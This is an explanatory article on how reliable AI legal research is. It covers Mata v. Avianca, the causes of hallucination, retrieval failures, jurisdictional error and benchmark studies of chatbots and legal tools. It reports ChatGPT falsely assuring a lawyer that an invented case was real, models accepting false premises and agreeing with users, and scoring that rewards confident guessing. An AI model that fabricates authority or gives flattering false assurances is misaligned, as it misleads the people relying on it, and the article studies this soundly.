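# How reliable AI is for legal work, and the risks of using it without local validation

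## How a language model answers a legal question and how the answer can be wrong

Lawyers, courts, public bodies and people without a lawyer now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look up the law, draft documents and answer legal questions. Many of the answers are good, but others cite court decisions that do not exist, misdescribe real ones, or give the law of another country or an earlier year. The bad answers often read as fluently as the good ones. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. The best-known example in law is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023.

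### Mata v. Avianca

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes Roberto Mata's suit against the airline Avianca, which alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a reply that quoted several decisions to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Peter LoDuca signed the reply without having read any of the cases. His colleague Steven Schwartz had researched and written it.

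Avianca's lawyers were the first to notice, and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they found did not support the points made. Castel could not find the missing cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca sent excerpts of all but one. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and its docket number belonged to another case. The text began as a claim over a death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

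Schwartz got the cases from ChatGPT, which he mistook for a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then asked for case law in support, then for more cases. When he later asked whether *Varghese* was real, the chatbot replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He gave most weight to the lawyers' continued defense of the cases after both Avianca and the court had questioned them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April. The same day, he dismissed Mata's suit, holding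 that a bankruptcy does not pause the Convention's time limit, so the rule Schwartz had asked ChatGPT to support was also wrong.

### Why a false citation looks like a true one

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which word or part of a word comes next. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. According to the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), a public chatbot produces the combination of words that its model predicts to be most likely, rather than answering from an authoritative database, and its output may be inaccurate.

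Consider the citation that came with *Varghese*: 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It stands for volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, page 1339, in a decision of the Eleventh Circuit from 2019. Thousands of American citations have this shape, so a model can learn the shape thoroughly. Which name goes with which numbers is another matter, because no pattern connects them. (At that spot in the real volume 925 is *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court.)

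In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give this a mathematical form. They imagine a yes/no exam in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts as answering "valid" whenever it assigns a statement more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least roughly twice its error rate on this exam. The exact bound subtracts the ratio of valid to erroneous statements and a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Both are small for a fact like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model does little better than chance on the exam, so it must generate many errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this first training should get at least 20% of birthdays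 wrong.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models are presumably prone to the same error with rarely cited decisions as with the birthdays of people who are not famous, though the researchers did not test case law.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never invent a case, and developers do train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false answers. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it declines to answer. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same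 guess would score −0.6 on average, and declining to answer would be better.

Human ratings used in training can also introduce error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of explanations that raters prefer responses that agree with them, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. This is relevant to Schwartz's first prompt, which told ChatGPT which conclusion to reach. The review also covers a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs, and some evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A legal tool can therefore flag many of its weak answers even though it is bound to fail on some inputs.

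Asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation is therefore a poor check. Unless the system runs a search, it generates the second answer the same way it generated the first.

### Retrieval, and where errors enter

The obvious fix is to have the system search a document collection first and then write its answer from what it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare it to an open-book exam. Commercial legal research tools use RAG with databases of cases and statutes, and general-purpose chatbots use it when they search the web before answering.

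Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools in 2024: Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May. The preprint of their study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), traces wrong answers back through the stages of retrieval. The products tested are now old. LexisNexis had released a second version before the preprint was final, and *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published in the web journal on law and technology LLRX, urges caution for this reason. The examples still show how errors arise, though the error rates may have changed.

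The user types a question, and the software converts it into a form it can search with, often an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Errors can start at this step because people seldom name the legal issue in their question. One test question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over deaths in a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI returned material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

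Most systems search for documents by ranking how closely their text resembles the query, but in law a close resemblance is weak evidence that a document is relevant. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case in which one party had the surname Luther.

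**The selected passages.** The system passes the model a few documents or extracts. An extract from a judgment may contain only one side's argument, or a rule without the exception that follows it. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case on tax court deadlines. The researchers could not tell whether the extract lacked the crucial information or the model missed it, because the vendors do not show exactly which text the model receives.

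A model can misread a passage even when it has been given the right one. Westlaw's tool described a court as recognising players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only reporting what the defendant company had announced. A model may also rely more on its training than on the passage. This is a particular risk with exceptions to a rule, because the training text is likely to contain far more about the general rule.

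Adding citations can also introduce a fault. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out any that the database had flagged as bad law. If so, it removed the links from the statements that lawyers most needed to check.

The products tended to fail at different stages. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool but 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, where poor retrieval was the most common cause at 47%. One error could have several causes. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool.

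### What makes a legal source count

A true statement from a good source is enough in most fields, but in law it also matters who issued the source, where it applies, and whether it is still valid.

A jurisdiction is the area, and often the subject matter, over which a legislature or court has power. A court must follow the statutes in force in its jurisdiction and, in countries with a common-law tradition such as the United States and England, the decisions of the courts above it. These sources are called binding, while others, such as foreign decisions, textbooks and dissenting opinions, are only persuasive, which means a judge may find them helpful but is free to ignore them. The binding part of a judgment is its holding, the ruling needed to decide the case, and does not include remarks the judge makes in passing. Countries with civil codes rank their sources differently.

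Software can easily miss the ranking of courts, which is basic knowledge for lawyers. In 2024, Westlaw's tool generated an answer saying that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court has the power to do.

The law also changes as legislatures amend statutes and higher courts overrule earlier decisions. For thirty years, American courts judged abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. Articles and judgments from those years that apply the test remain online and in databases, and nothing in their wording shows that the test no longer applies.

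The same legal answer can be right in one place and wrong in another. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a California trial court's order presented as controlling law in a housing dispute in British Columbia. Applying the law of the wrong place, or ignoring the authority that binds the court, is commonly called jurisdictional slippage. It is a greater concern for small jurisdictions than for large ones. In October 2025, the UK Judiciary warned judges that the models' view of the law is often based heavily on American and historic law, and it listed American spelling and overseas cases among the signs that a litigant had used AI.

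### The kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabricated citation: the case, statute or quotation does not exist | ChatGPT produced *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which no court ever decided. |
| Misgrounded answer: the source is real but does not support the statement | The invented *Varghese* text cited *In re Rimstat* on bankruptcy stays. *Rimstat* is a real decision about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. |
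| Outdated law | Lexis+ AI gave the *Casey* test as current after the Supreme Court had overruled it. |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A tool offers a California order as binding in British Columbia. |
| Accepted false premise: the question contains a legal mistake and the answer goes along with it | A user asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined it. Ask Practical Law AI left the mistake standing and added false details. |
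| Omission: a controlling authority or material fact is missing, and nothing in the text shows it | Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. It left out that the court in *Byrd* had struck the ban down. |

The categories overlap; the Missouri answer, for example, is both outdated and incomplete. Some errors are much harder to catch than others. A lawyer can expose a fabricated case in a minute by typing its citation into a free database. A misgrounded answer takes longer because someone has to open the source and read it. Omissions are the hardest, because a lawyer can check every citation in an answer, find each one sound, and still not learn of the missing case.

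The hallucination rate a company claims depends on what it counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. They use a far stricter standard, counting an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. But they also code a partly complete answer as correct if everything in it is true, so they don't count some omissions.

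### Five tests for a legal claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz, two computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, propose to judge each claim in an answer together with the authority behind it. They write W(c, a, k) for a relation between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which records such things as the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The claim has what they call legal warrant when the authority passes five tests:

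1. It exists.
2. It applies in the jurisdiction and circumstances at hand.
3. It is current on the date of the question.
4. It has the status the answer gives it, such as binding.
5. It supports the claim.

The tests would apply only to consequential claims, meaning those whose truth could change what the user does, such as a claim about a deadline or a right to a remedy.

The paper's main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. A tool might answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which is real and does set a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 and relied on the tool's answer would give up an appeal that was still open.

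A tool could avoid every unsupported claim by refusing to say anything, so Taranukhin and Shwartz separately score whether it chose the right response: to answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct the question or abstain. In the appeal example, replying only "consult a lawyer" fails because the tool could have stated the 60-day rule.

There is little evidence for the scheme so far. The pilot tested no actual model. It used six deliberately awkward questions with three answers to each, all written by hand, which yielded 42 pairs of claim and authority. It shows that an answer can cite a real source on the right topic and still lack warrant. Each pair got a single verdict on warrant as a whole, not a score on each of the five tests. The paper acknowledges that the pilot does not show how often real tools fail, and that the case for the scheme would be weaker if judging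 warrant seldom changed the verdict of simpler measures. It also estimates that applying the tests to a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. A reader can still use the five tests as a checklist for a single answer without a benchmark.

### A tenancy question

Suppose two neighbouring provinces, Easton and Weston, each have their own tenancy law. Everything in this example is invented. In December 2026, a tenant tells a chatbot that the heating has been broken for three weeks and the landlord will not fix it. The tenant asks whether tenants may pay for the repair and deduct the cost from the rent. The chatbot says they may. It adds that section 12 of the Tenancy Act allows deductions of up to one month's rent and that the court confirmed this in *Hall v. Marsh*.

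Does the authority exist? The tenant looks up both references and finds them. Many people would stop here, reassured.

Section 12 does not apply, because it is part of Weston's Act and the tenant lives in Easton. In Easton, a tenant who pays less than the full rent without an order from the housing tribunal risks eviction. The answer is therefore wrong for this tenant, who could lose the flat by acting on it.

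If the tenant lived across the border in Weston, section 12 would apply, but the chatbot gave an old version of it, which most advice websites still show. Weston's legislature amended the section in July 2026. The limit is now half a month's rent, and the tenant must first give the landlord 14 days' written notice.

*Hall v. Marsh* is a decision of a single trial judge, and Weston's tribunal does not have to follow it. The phrase "The court confirmed this" therefore makes the point sound more settled than it is.

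Finally, *Hall* supports a much narrower claim than the one in the answer. The judge allowed the deduction because the landlord had agreed to it by email, so the case does not help a tenant whose landlord refuses.

A good first reply would have been short. It would have asked where the tenant lives and whether the landlord has had written notice, explained how to request a repair in writing, and warned against paying less rent until the local rule was clear.

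### Local validation

Only the first of the five tests can be settled without knowing where the tenant lives; the other four require knowledge of the local law, whether Easton's or Weston's. An adviser in Easton can therefore learn rather little from a tool's score on American bar exam questions or on Weston's tenancy law. Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise say of their own scheme that a model might do well on federal appeal deadlines and badly on state housing law, and that the labels for a source's status have to be rewritten for each legal system.

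Local validation means testing a tool on the law, language, tasks and users of a place before people there rely on it. For example, a housing charity in Easton would put questions like this tenant's, in tenants' own words, to the exact version of the tool it plans to use. An Easton housing lawyer would then mark the answers against the law in force that day.

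## Tests of general-purpose models on legal questions

Without a legal database or a web search, a language model can answer only from what it learned in training. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such answers since 2023. In the first large study, the best model was wrong on more than half of the questions. In a test from November 2026, one model cited more than 6,000 sections of law from memory and invented none of them. Models improved a great deal between the two tests, but the tasks were also very different, and published error rates depend heavily on the task.

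### Questions about American cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models that were current in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 (the November 2023 preview) and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the American federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where cases start). They put fourteen kinds of question about these decisions to the models, in more than 800,000 queries. The easy questions were about which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Others called for a quotation, or were about whether the court had upheld the ruling under appeal. The hardest were about what the court had held or whether two decisions agreed.

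For nine of the fourteen questions, the researchers could compare each answer with existing records. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that did not match, and a refusal to answer did not count as a hallucination. No database listed the answers to the other five questions, such as what a case's central holding was, so the researchers asked the model each question twice, with a setting that lets its answers vary, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. This method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so the rates for these five questions are minimums.

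On the questions with a known answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. GPT-3.5 had the second-lowest rate, at 69%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, and PaLM 2 had the third-lowest. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did about as well as random guessing. When asked for a case's central holding, they hallucinated at least 63% of the time. They did best when asked whether a case existed, but partly because they tended to say yes to any case, including fake ones, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked about *Varghese*.

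The study also included questions with false premises. Some asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented in that case, and others asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. The models often made up a dissent or a year. In a summary of the study, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) singles out GPT-3.5 and suggests that its training to follow instructions is the likely cause. Llama 2 seldom accepted the false premise, but often only because it said that a real judge or case did not exist.

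A model that is often wrong could still be useful if it reliably indicated when it was unsure. To test this, Dahl and colleagues extracted a confidence score for each answer, sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and compared the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four, but its confidence scores were less reliable than those of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. LLRX interprets the study as finding no correlation between confidence and accuracy, which overstates the result, at least for PaLM 2.

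Papers from 2026, such as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, still quote error rates of 58% to 88%. Those rates come from four old models answering questions about randomly chosen cases, many of them obscure. The models did better on famous cases, but for three of the four, errors on Supreme Court decisions fell sharply only among roughly the most prominent 10%.

### Citations in drafted documents

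Lawyers much more often ask a chatbot for an argument and let it choose the cases, as Schwartz did, than ask about a case picked at random. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this use on eight generations of default models from the free version of ChatGPT, from a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 of late 2025. The researchers collected real court filings with fabricated citations and derived 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt describes a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny her a waiver of court fees.

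The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American judgments. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed, or if its name belonged to one case and its volume and page numbers to another.

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). GPT-5.1 still fabricated citations only about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5.

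These rates are per citation. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one fabrication, compared with 12% for the best GPT-4o. Real errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. But the rates leave out real cases cited for points they don't support.

The experiment does not explain the rise. Newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, and a model is more likely to get an obscure case wrong. But a GPT-4o model cited the least-known cases of all, so obscurity alone cannot account for the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models.

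Results look far worse when models must name particular authorities instead of choosing their own. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described the legal problems in 1,000 recent American judgments and asked 21 models to name the authorities each court had cited. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model invented cases, because models also lost points for naming real, relevant cases that the court had not cited. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty. The prompt had told the models to act as experts and list citations directly, which did little to encourage them to abstain. Adding an instruction about uncertainty reduced confident wrong answers but did not make the citations more accurate.

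### When the right authority is missing

Sometimes no available authority supports a point, and a good assistant has to say so. Demir (October 2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* using CaseHOLD, an existing dataset. American judges often cite a case and add its holding in brackets. CaseHOLD removes the bracketed holding from a passage and offers five real holdings to choose from, one of them correct. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

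The table shows both kinds of error. The first six models generate text. The last, Jev from the company TypeSafe, is a so-called decision model, which returns a probability for each option rather than text.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
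| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks but also declined to answer about one in four questions that it could have answered. Asking GPT-6 Luna for its confidence did not help much. In a 1,000-question pilot, its stated confidence averaged 91% when it picked a holding although none was right.

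Demir accepted an answer from Gemini only when a second decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Out of every 100 questions, adding the second model cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 but raised unnecessary checks by a person from 3.0 to 12.7. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, a ratio Demir calls k. Demir compares the two methods by a weighted total, which is k times the wrong citations plus the unnecessary checks. At k = 1, the second model brings no improvement. At k = 5, it lowers the total per 100 questions from 95 to about 60. Nobody has measured k for legal research, and it must differ between a first draft and an appeal brief.

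These rates are not a reliable guide to the best models of 2026, because Demir tested mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning setting. It is unclear whether more reasoning would help, since earlier work outside law found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. Demir also removed the right answer from almost a third of the questions. That share was a design choice, not an estimate of how often legal authority is missing in practice.

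### Checking a claim against its source

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether seven models could check legal citations. Each model received the full text of a New York Court of Appeals decision with one claim about it, and had to classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The 3,396 claims were based on 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. A language model wrote the claims in the style of real briefs and then introduced errors into most of them, for example by reversing the outcome, attributing the dissent's view to the majority, or adding a precedent that the court never mentioned.

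Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version) was right on 97% of the claims, and Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, on 81%. Gemini's score may be inflated, because the researchers used the same model to prepare the example claims and apparently to write the test claims. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, and 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. Llama accepted 49% of the unaddressed claims. The models had the most trouble catching added precedents.

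Some of these errors arose because models relied on legal knowledge from outside the decision. One claim described a case as an appeal over leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The decision gave only the number of the traffic statute, which does cover that offence. Most models accepted the claim. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the decision. Many lawyers would accept the claim too, so the strict rule slightly overstates the danger. But relying on outside knowledge also leads models to accept claims that are true in general, though the court never made them.

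The task is much easier when the model is given the right document. Liu and colleagues built a harder test in which the model had to find the cases itself, using search tools, and mark the faulty parts of short extracts from briefs. GPT-5 caught 84% of the planted errors, including every nonexistent case, but about 60% of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms (about 25% of its flags) but caught only 63% of the errors. Both often missed wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

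Incomplete databases also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as faulty, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A researcher who relies on one database can also mistake genuine citations for fabricated ones. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checks the same model answers against different collections of cases and finds that the reported hallucination rate depends on how complete the collection is. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by also using Westlaw when they measured fabrication.

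### The strongest models of late 2026

The broadest legal results for flagship models released in the second half of 2026 come from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 models on 500 questions drawn from decided Thai cases in 17 areas of law, with results as of 13 November 2026. Each question gives the facts and asks for the verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. Language models, calibrated against human examiners, grade the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's scheme.

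Answering from memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, Claude Fable 5.2 7.19 and GPT-6.1 Sol 6.90. No model with downloadable weights scored above 3.92. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

The near-zero rates are an advance, but they are for citations to statutes. If an Act has 100 sections, any number up to 100 refers to a real section, whereas an American case citation is right only if the name, volume and page all match. The best models may therefore still invent cases more often than they invent Thai sections.

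Models can also cite a real section that is wrong for the case. The researchers compared the cited sections with those the court relied on, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls for both missing and surplus sections. When the models answered from memory, none scored above about 0.60, though some of the surplus sections were probably relevant. When the researchers supplied the sections the court had relied on, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. The remaining errors were in applying the law to the facts, and checking the citations would not reveal them.

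### What the tests leave out

A test question built from a judgment presents the facts that a judge found important in an organized form. A client may leave out the decisive date, use everyday words for a legal concept, or start from a popular misconception. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without a lawyer may therefore get more hallucinations than the tests suggest. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it rather than measuring it.

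Tests in which a chatbot answers from memory also understate what it can do with web search. LLRX reports that ChatGPT with search scored 80% in a July 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, about level with the legal research tools. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), where the system first retrieved legal documents, GPT-5 did not hallucinate in several settings. But search helps only if the model uses it. In the Thai test, a search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six, and four of those six never ran a search.

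Results also go out of date quickly. The study of ChatGPT generations appeared in June 2026, but the newest model it covers is from late 2025. The law also changes. LLRX describes an exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended.

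Answer keys also become outdated as the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of the citations in part of their own earlier benchmark were out of date after two years. They also gave 13 open models the current text of sections that legislators had amended since the court's decision. Where the amendment had changed the rule at issue, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10, although most of the section numbers the models cited were still right. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they reviewed, from 19 jurisdictions, graded models on which version of the law they applied.

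## Tests of legal research tools that search a database

Since late 2023, the companies that own the large legal databases have sold AI research tools that search those databases before answering. They promised that this would keep invented law out of the answers. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, wrote that its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Researchers from Stanford and Yale tested the tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. Later studies of other systems have found faults in 4% to 48% of answers, and in one comparison AI tools outscored lawyers. Much of the variation between studies comes from how the testers chose their questions and what they counted as an error.

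### The first independent test

For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues compiled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before trying any of them on the products except one about abortion law. This prevented the researchers from choosing questions according to which ones the products got wrong.

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or time, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had false premises. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

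The researchers pasted each question into a new chat by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access. They graded the answers themselves. Another person graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported its main statements. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citations. It was a hallucination if even one statement was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

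| Product, tested March to May 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

With about 200 questions, chance could move a hallucination rate by five to seven percentage points either way, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is unlikely to be due to chance. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 (the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo), which answered without searching a database. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it decline to answer less often.

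Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it answered so few questions. Excluding incomplete answers, the rates are roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

Many of the errors came with real citations. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a California case on car searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. LexisNexis kept its promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations in this instance, because the link led to a real case. It may not always have done so, since Magesh and colleagues mention a report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

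Hallucinations were slightly more common on the questions about place and time, but there were also many on the bar exam questions. Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, where the grading was more lenient because a refusal also counted as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI, which searches cases and statutes, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' collection of how-to guides, checklists and articles. It did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called the comparison apples to oranges. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who ran Practical Law, wrote that the company had designed Ask Practical Law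 AI to decline questions outside its own material. Many of the test questions fell outside that material, so its 62% rate of incomplete answers partly reflects the tool's design.

The researchers wanted to test the Westlaw product, but Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access. Colbert wrote that the company gave them access in the days before publication, after it saw a draft, but Magesh and colleagues say it did so after the release.

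LawNext also found that the study twice quoted Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, out of context. Dahn had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not yet tested, and mainly about invented cases and statutes. Greg Lambert, who oversees research services at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the study's question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent to the Westlaw tool, and it corrected the mistake in the question.

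These objections to the first version were fair, but when the researchers added AI-Assisted Research in late May, it hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other products.

Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suspected that the study used types of question that customers rarely or never ask. His reply included neither the test questions nor a definition of accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with the study's 42%, but the 42% excludes answers that were incomplete but not false. If Thomson Reuters counted only false answers as failures, the comparable figure is 67%.

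LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had not contacted it, and that its own analysis indicated a much lower rate of hallucination. It had also released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after the tests. On 1 June, however, it used the researchers' results to advertise its product. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), it said that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI.

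Dahn was right that the questions were not typical. Magesh and colleagues made them difficult on purpose, to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested. The hard questions were enough to show that it had not. The study was not intended to estimate how often ordinary users encounter hallucinations, so 33% is not an estimate of Westlaw's error rate in everyday research, even for 2024.

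### A comparison with lawyers

Magesh and colleagues did not compare the tools with humans, so their figures do not show whether a lawyer would have done better. Vals AI included a human comparison in both of its legal reports.

The first, from February 2025, was mostly about working with documents. Its seven tasks included summarizing them and extracting data from them. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reports that Harvey, a legal AI assistant, had the highest overall score of four tools, followed by Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, CoCounsel entered only four of the tasks and beat the lawyers in all four. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI before publication.

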